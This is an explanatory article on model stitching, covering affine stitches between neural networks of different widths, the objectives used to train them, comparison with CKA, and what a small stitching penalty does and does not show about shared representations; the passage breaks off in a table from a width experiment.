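# Model stitching between networks of different widths, and what a successful stitch shows

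## How model stitching works and what it is meant to show

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher joins the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small trained map, then measures how well the joined network performs a task. Researchers usually take good performance as a sign that the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways, though they disagree about how much it shows.

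The method matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, because much of the detailed work in that field concerns small models. For example, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied language models with at most two layers, hoping to find patterns that would apply to larger models such as GPT-3, which had 96. If a researcher works out which intermediate quantities a small network computes and how its later layers use them to produce the output, the practical question is whether a larger network has the same mechanism.

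Repeating the whole analysis on the larger network takes a lot of work. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that it would take far less if findings carried over, but that many known circuits (groups of components that together perform one computation) are specific to a model or a task. Across three tasks, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) also found that the type of attention a model uses predicted the shape of its circuits better than its size did. Circuits in models with grouped-query attention sat in one or two attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text, while circuits in models with ordinary multi-head attention spread over tens to hundreds of heads. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a mechanism found in the smaller network also exists in the larger one, and stitching looks like an easier way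 to check than repeating the analysis.

### The stitched network

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's width. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the parameters of these functions. Freezing a network means keeping its weights fixed while something else trains. In a convolutional network for images, a layer produces a vector at each position of a grid laid over the image. Each vector has one value per channel, and the layer's width is the number of channels.

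Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. The running sum, which starts from the token's initial embedding, is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of values in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A small model's activations therefore do not fit the input of a large model's layer without conversion.

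Let the sender, A, be the network that supplies the early layers, and the receiver, B, the one that supplies the later layers. Write $A_{\le i}(x)$ for the activations of A at layer $i$ on an input $x$, and $B_{>j}$ for everything in B that comes after layer $j$. The stitch $S$ is the trained map between them, and the stitched network is

$$F(x) = B_{>j}\big(S(A_{\le i}(x))\big),$$

that is, B after layer $j$, applied to the stitch, applied to A up to layer $i$. Both networks stay frozen, and only $S$ trains.

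Most work uses an affine stitch. If $h$ is a sender activation of width $d_A$, written as a row, then

$$S(h) = hP + b,$$

where $P$ is a matrix with $d_A$ rows and $d_B$ columns and $b$ is a vector of length $d_B$. Nothing in the formula requires equal widths, although the smaller width caps the rank of $P$ and so limits what the stitch can carry across.

The standard forms differ only in where they apply this map. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes the stitch for image networks as a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channel vector at every position of the grid. If the two grids differ in size, a resizing step comes first. For transformers, the stitch applies the same affine map to every token's vector. In both cases the stitch cannot move information from one position to another, so B's later layers must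 gather any information that A has not yet gathered at a given token by layer $i$.

A number then has to express how well the stitched network works. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined the stitching penalty as the loss of the stitched network minus the loss of the intact receiver, with the best stitch that the chosen family $\mathcal{S}$ allows:

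$$\text{penalty} = \min_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>j} \circ S \circ A_{\le i}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss or the error rate on the task, and $\circ$ means that one function feeds the next. (Strictly, the definition takes an infimum, because a minimum may not exist.) A penalty near zero means that B's later layers work about as well on A's activations as on B's own, and a negative penalty means that they work better on A's.

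Researchers usually cannot compute the minimum exactly, so they train a stitch on one set of data and estimate the penalty on another. This estimate depends on how well the training went. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched one large vision model, DINOv2, into another, SigLIP2, at layer 2 of 24, using a small two-layer network as the stitch. When they trained the stitch on the task from a random start, the stitched model classified 25.1% of test images correctly. When they first trained the same stitch to reproduce SigLIP2's final features, and only then on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7%, although the two vision models had not changed. A large penalty may therefore mean only that the training missed a good stitch, so a failed stitch is rather weak evidence that two networks differ.

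### Two ways to train the stitch

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, gave the two basic training methods their names. Task-loss matching trains the stitch so that the stitched network gives the right final outputs. With training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a loss function $\ell$ that grows as an output departs from the answer, it looks for

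$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\Big(B_{>j}\big(S(A_{\le i}(x_k))\big),\ y_k\Big).$$

The error signal travels back from the output through B's frozen later layers to $P$ and $b$. A variant uses the intact B's output probabilities as training targets instead of the correct answers, so the stitched network learns to imitate B, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two versions gave highly correlated results, but Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, report that their results can diverge.

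Direct matching ignores the final output. It trains the stitch to reproduce the activations that B itself has at layer $j$ on the same input:

$$\min_{P,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big\lVert S(A_{\le i}(x_k)) - B_{\le j}(x_k)\big\rVert^2.$$

The double bars denote Euclidean length, and $B_{\le j}(x_k)$ is the receiver's activation vector at layer $j$. The fit uses no labels. For an affine stitch, it is a least-squares regression with a closed-form solution. If the matrix $H_A$ contains the sender's activations, with one row per example and a column of ones added for $b$, and $H_B$ contains the receiver's, the best coefficients are $H_A^{+}H_B$. Here $H_A^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that have none. The later layers of B are used only after the fit, when the researcher runs the stitched network to test how well it works.

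Direct matching also takes less compute. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched smaller language models to larger ones. They chose a squared-error objective of this kind because training on next-word prediction would have meant sending gradients through the back halves of both models.

The two objectives err in opposite directions. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe task-loss matching as forgiving because it accepts any activation from which B produces the right output, even one that B would never produce. They call direct matching penalizing because it counts every discrepancy against the stitch, including discrepancies in directions that B's later layers ignore. A stitching penalty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which objective was used.

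### Origins, and the difference from geometric scores

The method comes from computer vision. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014, presented at CVPR 2015), Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether convolutional networks with different weights capture the same visual information. They replaced the early layers of AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, with those of other networks, trained a stitching layer on the classification task, and named the results "Franken-CNNs".

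Intact AlexNet had a top-1 error of 43%, meaning that its first guess was wrong that often. The error stayed at 43% when its first convolutional layer was replaced, using a trained stitch, with one from another network trained on the same ImageNet data. It rose to 50% when all five convolutional layers came from that network, and to 65% when they came from a network trained to recognise places. Without a stitch, the error was above 99%. Two networks may number their channels differently even if they compute the same things, so the high error without a stitch is not evidence that the networks compute different things. This possible mismatch is also why the method needs a trained map.

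Other researchers compare the two networks' activations directly and never feed one network's activations into the other. The best-known score of this kind is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. The idea is to ask which inputs each layer treats as alike. One runs the same $n$ examples through both networks, stacks the activations in matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ (this time without the column of ones), and subtracts each column's mean. In its linear form,

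$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H_B^{\top} H_A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_A^{\top} H_A\rVert_F\ \lVert H_B^{\top} H_B\rVert_F},$$

where $\top$ marks the transpose and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals what one gets by taking the dot product between every pair of examples in A, doing the same in B, multiplying the two tables entry by entry, and adding up all the products. Since the tables are $n$ by $n$ whatever the widths, CKA handles unequal networks without any trained map. It runs from 0 to 1, and it does not change if one rotates either set of activations or scales it uniformly.

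Bansal and colleagues describe several advantages of stitching over CKA. Stitching can show that network A stitches well into B even when B does not stitch well into A, whereas CKA is symmetric. The stitching penalty is also measured in units of the task, so a penalty of 3 percentage points is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9. Their best argument is a thought experiment in which a thousand random, useless values are appended to a layer's activations. The layer's CKA with the original falls, although nothing of interest has changed, while a stitch can give the useless values zero weight and perform as before. But a stitch can also discard or rescale real structure, which is a problem for the method.

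### What a small penalty could support

A small penalty could support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the sender's activations at layer $i$ contain the information B's later layers need to reach the right answers, in a form the stitch can bring out. This follows almost by definition if the penalty stays small on new data, but it is a modest conclusion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that researchers spent years training simple classifiers on activations and built a rich catalogue of what those activations contained. They caution that one must think carefully about what can be concluded from the presence of information in a network.

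A stronger claim is that the two layers encode the same quantities, arranged in the same way up to a change of coordinates. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives an example of how this claim can fail while the claim about information holds. One network learns to classify birds by their shape, another by their plumage. If the plumage network has already sorted its inputs by species at layer $i$, the stitch may only have to map each species to some activation that the shape network's later layers label correctly. The stitched network would then classify the birds correctly, although the plumage network might never have represented shape.

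The researcher with the small network wants to show something stronger still, that the two networks compute in the same way. Matching outputs do not establish this. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two networks can behave alike and still use dissimilar representations. A further limit is that the stitched network runs neither A's layers after $i$ nor B's layers up to $j$. If the small network is the sender and the mechanism is in its layers after $i$, the stitched network never runs that mechanism. If the small network is the receiver, the mechanism does run, on activations from the large network. Success then suggests that the large network holds usable inputs for the mechanism, but the large network's own later layers, which the stitched network leaves out, might do something quite different with them.

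Even the claim about encoding is open to doubt, because the stitch is itself trained and may succeed because of what it can compute rather than what the two networks share. This problem is the capacity confound. In the extreme case, a stitch as powerful as a whole network could translate almost any activations into almost any others, so a small penalty would be little evidence about A and B. Lenc and Vedaldi raised a version of this problem at the start, noting that if A's early layers lose no information about the input, some map from A's activations to B's must exist, so the interesting question is how simple that map is. Researchers usually respond by using affine stitches, but the main dispute is whether those are simple enough.

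Bansal and colleagues hold that a successful stitch shows shared representations. They stitched networks with different training histories at small penalties and concluded that good networks tend to learn similar internal representations. Smith and colleagues reject this inference. They successfully stitched together networks trained on unrelated tasks, and even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. They argue that success shows only that the receiving network can use the stitch's output. Others take a middle position and treat a stitch as evidence only once we know how large the penalty would be for two networks with nothing relevant in common. Balogh and Jelasity distrust task-loss matching but defend direct matching as a measure of similarity. Athanasiadis and colleagues keep stitching but add a test of whether the two networks ignore the same differences between inputs.

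## What an affine map can and cannot do between layers of unequal width

An affine stitch computes $S(h) = hP + b$, so each value it passes on is a weighted sum of the sender's values plus a constant. It can rotate, stretch, mix or discard directions, but it cannot multiply two of the sender's values together or apply a threshold. For example, suppose the sender has two independent values, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the receiver's own activation is their product. The product is uncorrelated with both values, so the best affine prediction of it is zero on every input.

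Despite this limit, an affine stitch can do roughly the work of one late layer, which is more than a change of coordinates. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) replaced the last of the 12 transformer layers in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with a fitted affine map. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 37.2 to 45.2, whereas deleting the layer with no replacement raised it to 170. Most of what the layer contributed on that text was therefore affine. Replacing five layers at once worked far worse.

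### Parameters and rank

The matrix $P$ has $d_A \times d_B$ entries and $b$ has $d_B$, so an affine stitch has $d_A d_B + d_B$ parameters. Pythia is a family of language models that share their training data and differ in size. Pythia-70m has width 512 and Pythia-160m has width 768, so a stitch from the first into the second has

$$512 \times 768 + 768 = 393{,}984$$

parameters. A stitch from Google's Gemma-2 2B (width 2,304) into Gemma-2 9B (width 3,584) has 8,261,120, or about 8.26 million. These numbers are small next to the networks: about 0.6% of the parameters in Pythia-70m, and less than 0.1% of those in the larger Gemma. They are large next to a few hundred training examples, which a map of this size can fit by chance.

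Reversing the direction changes only the length of $b$, so the parameter count is almost the same (393,728 from Pythia-160m into Pythia-70m). The rank of $P$ is more informative because it is the number of independent directions in which the stitch's output can vary. The rank cannot exceed the smaller width, which is 512 for the two Pythia models in either direction. The effect of this limit depends on whether the stitch maps out of the narrower network or into it.

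### From a narrow sender to a wide receiver

When the sender is narrower, the stitch's outputs lie in an affine subspace of the receiver's space with at most $d_A$ dimensions. For a stitch from Pythia-70m (width 512) into Pythia-160m (width 768), this leaves at least 256 independent directions along which the receiver's later layers get the same value on every input, set by $b$.

This puts a floor under the error in direct matching. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_{d_B}$ be the variances of the receiver's activations along their principal directions. (The first principal direction is the one along which the activations vary most, the second is the one at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.) Then for every affine stitch,

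$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S(h_A) - h_B \rVert^2 \ \ge\ \sum_{k = d_A + 1}^{d_B} \lambda_k ,$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two networks' activations on the same input and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The proof is short. The output of the stitch always lies on some flat surface of at most $d_A$ dimensions, so the error on an input is at least the distance from $h_B$ to that surface. The average squared distance is smallest when the surface passes through the mean of the receiver's activations and contains their top $d_A$ principal directions. What remains is the variance along all the other directions, which is the sum on the right.

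A stitch reaches this floor only if the sender's activations fix the receiver's position along each of those top directions through an affine formula. Usually they do not, and the error is larger. For the best affine stitch it equals

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B - \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{BA}\,\Sigma_A^{+}\,\Sigma_{AB}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets of activations, $\Sigma_{AB}$ and $\Sigma_{BA}$ hold the covariances between them, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. The first term is the receiver's total variance, and the second is the part that a regression on the sender explains.

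In real language models the floor can be very low. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 93% of the variance at the middle layer of Pythia-160M, and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. In Pythia-160M the other 767 directions share less than 7% of the variance. The 256 weakest of them can hold at most a third of that, so the floor at this layer for a sender of width 512 is at most about 2.2% of the total. The same arithmetic gives at most about 11% for stitching Gemma-2 2B into 9B. The concentration also changes with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan measured 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

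A low error floor does not show that a stitch can preserve what the later layers need, because squared error weights each direction by its variance and not by its use to those layers. If a stitch into Pythia-160M matched the dominant direction perfectly and left 2% of the total variance unexplained, it would have missed about 30% of the variance in the other directions. Quemy found that two directions carry 90% of the variance at the end of GPT-2 small, yet removing the variation along them did not hurt the model's performance. In a second test, small pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's predictions less than equally small pushes in random directions did. Csiszárik and colleagues had already found in convolutional networks that the size of a principal component is a poor indicator of the information it carries.

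The mismatch can also make a good stitch look bad. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between language models trained on different languages. It reports that the residuals at layer 8 had 79–93% of the norm of the target activations, yet did little harm to function. The paper explains that the residual lies mostly in directions where the target has little variance, and that the model does not read from those directions. The observation may well be right, but Quemy's results make the explanation doubtful as a general rule, since GPT-2 small reads most of the information it needs from low-variance directions.

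The practical question is therefore how many dimensions the receiver's later layers need. Quemy projected the final activations of six language models onto fewer and fewer dimensions and passed the result to each model's own output layer. All six needed between 70% and 90% of their width to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. GPT-2 medium needed 768 of its 1,024 dimensions, which is also the full width of GPT-2 small. Middle layers, where researchers more often stitch, seem to need somewhat fewer. From layer 3 of GPT-2 small onward, about 384 of 768 dimensions were enough to keep perplexity within 15% of normal.

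Chen and colleagues report a more direct measurement for the pairs they stitched. They trained a map up from the small model to the large one together with a map down, and penalised the two maps for failing to invert each other. They then mapped the large model's activations down to the small model's width and back up, and ran the rest of the large model on the result. None of the small model's layers are run in this round trip. The increase in loss is therefore an upper limit on the increase that the narrow width alone must cause, since some other map of the same rank might do better.

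| Pair | Widths | Receiver dimensions out of reach | Extra loss from the round trip | Extra loss from the full stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m into 160m | 512 → 768 | 256 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small into medium | 768 → 1,024 | 256 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2 2B into 9B | 2,304 → 3,584 | 1,280 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Losses are in nats (cross-entropy with natural logarithms). An extra 0.04 nats raises perplexity by about 4%, which agrees well with Quemy's figure for GPT-2 medium, although the two measurements come from different layers and texts. In all three pairs, the width limit accounts for at most a third of the stitching penalty. The rest must come from what the small model's activations lack, or from the way Chen and colleagues fitted the map.

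*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why such maps should exist. It proposes that affine maps relate models with the same tokenizer and training data, and it treats each model's activations as a projection of one shared space that is wider than either model. To get from the small model to the large one, the derivation recovers the shared vector from the small model's activations with a pseudoinverse, then projects it into the large model's space. But the pseudoinverse restores only the part of the shared vector that the small model kept, so the derivation is exact only if that part determines everything the large model keeps. This is impossible when the large model's activations vary in more than $d_A$ dimensions, and the map is then at best approximate, which the hypothesis allows.

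Bello and colleagues add that the map may not be unique, particularly when the source is narrower. In direct matching, least squares has a single solution whenever the sender's activations vary in all $d_A$ dimensions, however wide the receiver is, so the difference in width is not what makes the map non-unique. Task-loss matching can have many solutions, because any change to the stitch's output that doesn't affect the output of the receiver's later layers leaves the loss the same. Two equally good stitches between the same networks could therefore map a given direction in the small model to different directions in the large one.

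### From a wide sender to a narrow receiver

When the large network is the sender, $P$ has more rows than columns, so it maps at least $d_A - d_B$ independent directions in the sender's space to zero. This minimum is 256 from Pythia-160m into Pythia-70m, and 1,280 from Gemma-2 9B into 2B. If two inputs produce sender activations that differ only along directions that $P$ maps to zero, the stitched network gives the same output for both.

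Neither training objective measures this loss of information. Task-loss matching depends only on the final output, which the intact receiver produces without the discarded features. The formula above for the direct-matching error contains the receiver's total variance but not the sender's, so features found only in the sender do not affect the error. If the large network represents whether a sentence is sarcastic and the small one does not, the stitch can discard that information and still reach a penalty of zero and a perfect direct match.

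When the small network is the receiver, the penalty can therefore be small however much extra structure the large one has. Chen and colleagues' round trip partially checks for this, because running the large model's later layers on the restored activations shows what was lost at the narrow width. But they trained the downward map partly to make its output invertible, so it may preserve features of the large model that the small model doesn't use.

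### Why classifiers are easy to stitch

An affine map can also rearrange a small number of points freely, which explains why a stitch between two classifiers can succeed for uninteresting reasons.

Suppose that a classifier has $K$ classes and that the sender's activations at layer $i$ form $K$ tight clusters, one per class, with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. Suppose also that the centres are affinely independent, meaning that none of the $K-1$ differences $\mu_k - \mu_1$ is a combination of the others. Three centres must not lie on one line, four must not lie in one plane, and so on. This requires $d_A \ge K - 1$. Now choose any $K$ points $t_1, \dots, t_K$ in the receiver's space. An affine map exists with

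$$\mu_k P + b = t_k \quad \text{for every } k .$$

To build it, let $P$ send each difference $\mu_k - \mu_1$ to $t_k - t_1$, and set $b = t_1 - \mu_1 P$. Such a $P$ exists because the differences $\mu_k - \mu_1$ are linearly independent. For example, with three classes centred at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), $b$ is $t_1$ and the rows of $P$ are $t_2 - t_1$ and $t_3 - t_1$. The construction works for any receiver width.

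The stitch can therefore take as $t_k$ any activation that the receiver's later layers assign to class $k$, such as the receiver's own activation on one image of that class. A real input produces a sender activation $\mu_k + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is its offset from the class centre. The stitch maps this to $t_k + \varepsilon P$, and the receiver still answers correctly so long as $\varepsilon P$ is too short to move the point across a decision boundary. This is easy when clusters are tight and their centres are well separated, but hard when the centres are nearly dependent, because $P$ must then stretch small differences between them into large ones, which also stretches $\varepsilon$.

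The construction does not depend on why the inputs fell into clusters, so it also applies to the plumage and shape networks described earlier. Ten classes need only nine dimensions. Smith and colleagues, who stitched clustered random noise into trained classifiers, also attribute such successful stitches largely to clustering.

Trained classifiers tend to form clusters of this kind. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) describe neural collapse, in which the top-layer activations shrink towards their class means late in training and the means move to equal distances and angles from one another. Means in that arrangement are affinely independent. The full pattern requires the same condition, $d_A \ge K - 1$, along with balanced classes, clean labels and training that continues after the training error reaches zero.

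Collapse can also erase the features that produced the clusters. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers to map descriptions such as "dark red, small circle" to one of eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, the activations for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. Later, in the larger models, the distances between the eight groups became more equal, and the traces of shared colour and shape faded. They found that grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while colour and shape could remain visible in earlier layers. The cluster argument is therefore strongest for stitches that take their input from a late layer, since the clusters may not have formed at an early layer and the argument gives no guarantee without them.

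### Why the argument is weaker for language models

A language model also chooses among classes, since it predicts the next token, but it has too many classes for a stitch to place all their centres freely. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and GPT-2 small has width 768, so at most 769 cluster centres can be affinely independent. Fixing where 769 such centres go determines the whole stitch. Every other centre is a weighted combination of those 769, with weights that add up to one, and the stitch must send it to the same combination of their targets. The remaining 49,000 or so centres would land in the right places only if the two models arranged their tokens in compatible ways, which is the kind of similarity a stitch is meant to detect.

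There may not be a tight cluster for each token. Wu and Papyan point out that language modelling meets none of the conditions for neural collapse. Some tokens are far more common than others, developers rarely train for more than a few passes over the data, and the same context can have several continuations. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, more than half the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. A good model must represent that uncertainty, because its loss depends on the probabilities it assigns and not only on its top prediction.

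In a transformer, a stitch must also preserve the information that attention uses at later tokens. The activation at one token contributes to predictions further along in the text as well as to the prediction of the next token. If a stitch preserved only the identity of the next token, the attention heads in the receiver's later layers would lack the other information they need from earlier tokens.

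The argument still has some force, because a stitch only has to reach regions where the receiver gives good probabilities, not exact points, and common tokens make up much of any text. Quemy found that GPT-2 small's prediction survived compression to eight dimensions for 34% of tokens, but needed more than 128 for 39%. Wu and Papyan trained models of many sizes on TinyStories and found that activations for the same next token were closer together in models that were larger or trained longer, though they did not fully collapse. A stitch could therefore get the easy tokens right by sorting activations coarsely and still have a sizeable overall loss.

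The choice of test matters more. Researchers who study mechanisms often use narrow tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a given subject. If they train and score a stitch on that choice alone, there are only two classes, and the classifier argument applies in full. The stitch can succeed using one dimension that separates singular from plural subjects, however the sender computes it. A test of average loss on ordinary text is much harder to pass this way.

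### A worked example: addition

Two networks may differ in the mechanism under study even when a stitch between them gives the right output on every possible input. In one example, the receiver's activation at layer $j$ is the pair $(a, b)$, two numbers read from the input, and its later layers add them. (Here $b$ is an input, not the stitch's constant term, which is zero in this example.) The sender has already added the two numbers by layer $i$, where its activation is the single number $c = a + b$. The sender's width is therefore $d_A = 1$ and the receiver's is $d_B = 2$.

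Consider the stitch

$$S(c) = (c,\ 0), \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the inputs 3 and 4, the sender produces 7, the stitch maps it to (7, 0), and the receiver adds 7 and 0 to get 7. The stitched network also returns the correct sum for every other pair of numbers, so the stitching penalty is exactly zero. But the intact receiver would have had (3, 4) at this layer, whereas in the stitched network its addition step only adds zero to a finished sum. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the zero penalty that the sender also keeps two addends at layer $i$.

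Many other stitches work equally well. For any number $\alpha$, the map $c \mapsto (\alpha c,\ (1-\alpha)c)$ gives the right total, and task-loss matching has no reason to prefer one of them. Direct matching does choose. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent, with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The best linear prediction of $a$ from $c$ has slope

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a, c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

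and the same holds for $b$, so the best stitch is $S(c) = (c/2,\ c/2)$. On 3 and 4 it produces (3.5, 3.5), and the receiver again outputs 7.

The stitch $(c/2, c/2)$ has an error of $a - c/2 = (a-b)/2$ in the first coordinate, with variance $\sigma^2/2$, and an error of the same size in the second. The total error variance is $\sigma^2$, half of the receiver's total variance of $2\sigma^2$. No affine stitch can do better, because the receiver has equal variance in two directions and an affine map from the sender can cover only one, which gives the floor of $\sigma^2$ derived earlier. The stitch $(c, 0)$ has errors of $-b$ and $b$, with a total variance of $2\sigma^2$, so it explains none of the receiver's variance even though it always gives the correct answer.

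In this case direct matching detects a difference that the penalty misses, but it no longer does if the two networks swap roles. The sender then has $(a, b)$ and the receiver has $c$. The stitch $S(a, b) = a + b$ maps (3, 4) to 7, and both the penalty and the direct-matching error are zero. The stitch itself performs the addition, whereas the sender's own later layers might multiply or compare $a$ and $b$ and never add them. The stitch also maps (3, 4) and (5, 2) to the same value, so it discards the difference between $a$ and $b$, which a comparison would need, without raising either error.

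Equal widths would not remove the problem. If the first sender had a second, irrelevant value $u$ beside $c$, both networks would have width 2, and the stitch could ignore $u$ and send $c$ to $(c, 0)$ as before. If the receiver's later layers also had to output $a - b$, however, no stitch from $c$ alone could succeed, because the sum of two numbers does not determine their difference. How much a small penalty rules out therefore depends on how many separate ways the receiver's later layers use their input, and on whether the test data cover those uses.

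## The case that a successful stitch shows shared representations

Bansal and colleagues make the fullest argument that a successful stitch reveals shared representations. They began with two pictures of what training might produce. In the "snowflakes" picture, each successful network works in its own way, so two networks trained from different random weights could have incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations. For instance, all good image classifiers would have curve detectors, and better classifiers would have better ones.

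The Anna Karenina picture leads to two predictions. Early layers from one good network should work in another, even if the two had different starting weights, training methods or data. Early layers from a better network should also improve a weaker one, because they would supply better versions of the features that the weaker network's later layers already use. There would be no reason to expect either result if each network learned its own distinct representations.

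### Networks that stitch at every layer

To test the first prediction, Bansal and colleagues took pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They replaced the receiver's first layer with the sender's, then its first two layers, and so on until only the sender was left, training a new stitch each time. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The architectures included ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its result to its input) at three widths, a related 164-layer network, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. At every layer, the stitched network's error stayed within about 3 percentage points of the receiver's. Pairs trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

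They called this property stitching connectivity, and conjectured that almost any two runs of the same training procedure have it. Stitching could easily have failed, because a large network can fit its training data with a vast number of different weight settings, even excluding those that only renumber its neurons, and some of these settings would classify by memorising particular images. The receiver's later layers had been trained with only one set of early layers, yet they worked with another set at every depth after a linear adjustment.

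The same held for networks trained very differently. Self-supervised methods learn features from images without labels, and a simple classifier is then trained on those features to predict the labels. Bansal and colleagues stitched each of three self-supervised ResNet-50 networks into one trained on ImageNet with labels throughout, and the penalty never exceeded about 5 points. On CIFAR-10, a similar pair had a maximum penalty of 3 points, although the CKA between their layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The researchers concluded that the differences CKA detects lie in directions that do not matter for classification.

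Poor labels did little harm to early layers. The first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well in a stitch as the first half of one trained on all ten classes. The same was true when half of the training labels were randomised, but not when all of them were. The labels did matter in later layers. As Bansal and colleagues say, the Anna Karenina claim is therefore strongest for early layers.

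Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar results. With affine stitches trained on the task loss, pairs of ResNet-20 networks kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and at least 80% at the worst layer. The researchers also stitched a network trained on ImageNet into one that labels photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes. At the deepest layer, the stitched network kept 97% of the receiver's accuracy. But always giving the more common answer for each attribute would keep 87.6%, so the stitch lost about a quarter of the receiver's improvement over that baseline.

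### Whether the stitch aligns or learns

These results are evidence of similarity only if the stitch contributes little. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the stitch's capacity is a confound but argue that their stitch is too simple for it to matter. They present their stitch as a compromise between using no stitch and retraining everything after the sender's layers. They found that such retraining can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

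A linear stitch is very limited. In a plain convolutional network, it can be merged into a neighbouring layer, because two consecutive linear maps are equivalent to one. The stitched network then has the same architecture as the originals, and all but one of its layers come from them.

Two checks were used to support the argument. In the first, untrained senders gave high penalties at later layers. In the second, the stitch could combine activations from a neighbourhood of up to 9×9 grid positions, which takes 81 times as many weights as the usual 1×1 version, and the error hardly changed. If the stitch's own computation had explained the success, a larger stitch should have performed better. But this check used two ResNet-18s that already stitched at almost no penalty, so a larger stitch had almost no room to improve. A pair that failed with the small stitch would have been a better test.

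The argument is in effect an inference to the best explanation. If two networks compute the same intermediate quantities in the same order, a linear map should be able to join them at every depth, and it can. How much this supports the Anna Karenina picture depends on how unlikely the result would be if the picture were false.

A successful stitch at the last layer would not be surprising. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove that when only a linear output layer follows a linear stitch, the best stitched network has exactly the sender's error. The stitch and the output layer together form a linear readout of the sender's activations, and training can find the readout that the sender uses, provided the receiver's output layer can produce every combination of class scores. Any two equally accurate networks will therefore stitch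 at zero penalty there, whatever they represent. At the earliest layers, even untrained senders did well, so most of the evidence comes from the layers in between.

### The width experiment

Stitching connectivity concerns networks of the same architecture, so it does not cover a small network and a large one. The most relevant result for that comparison is a width experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which tested their second prediction, that more resources give better versions of the same features. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 0.25, 1 and 2 times the standard width, with the same depth. The stitch was a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, before and after it.

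Narrower networks improved when a wider network supplied the layers before the stitch, so the stitching penalty was negative, but the reverse did not improve wider networks. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was between 0.7 and 0.9, with low values in early layers where the stitching penalty was small. Bansal and colleagues interpret the stitching result as confirming that wider networks learn better versions of the same features, which a narrower network's later layers can use without retraining.

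But the stitch also changed from one sender to the next. With the standard network as receiver, whose first layer has 64 channels, the convolution in the stitch has these dimensions:

| Sender | Sender channels | Weights in the stitch | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× width | 16 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1× width | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2× width | 128 | 8,192 | 64 |

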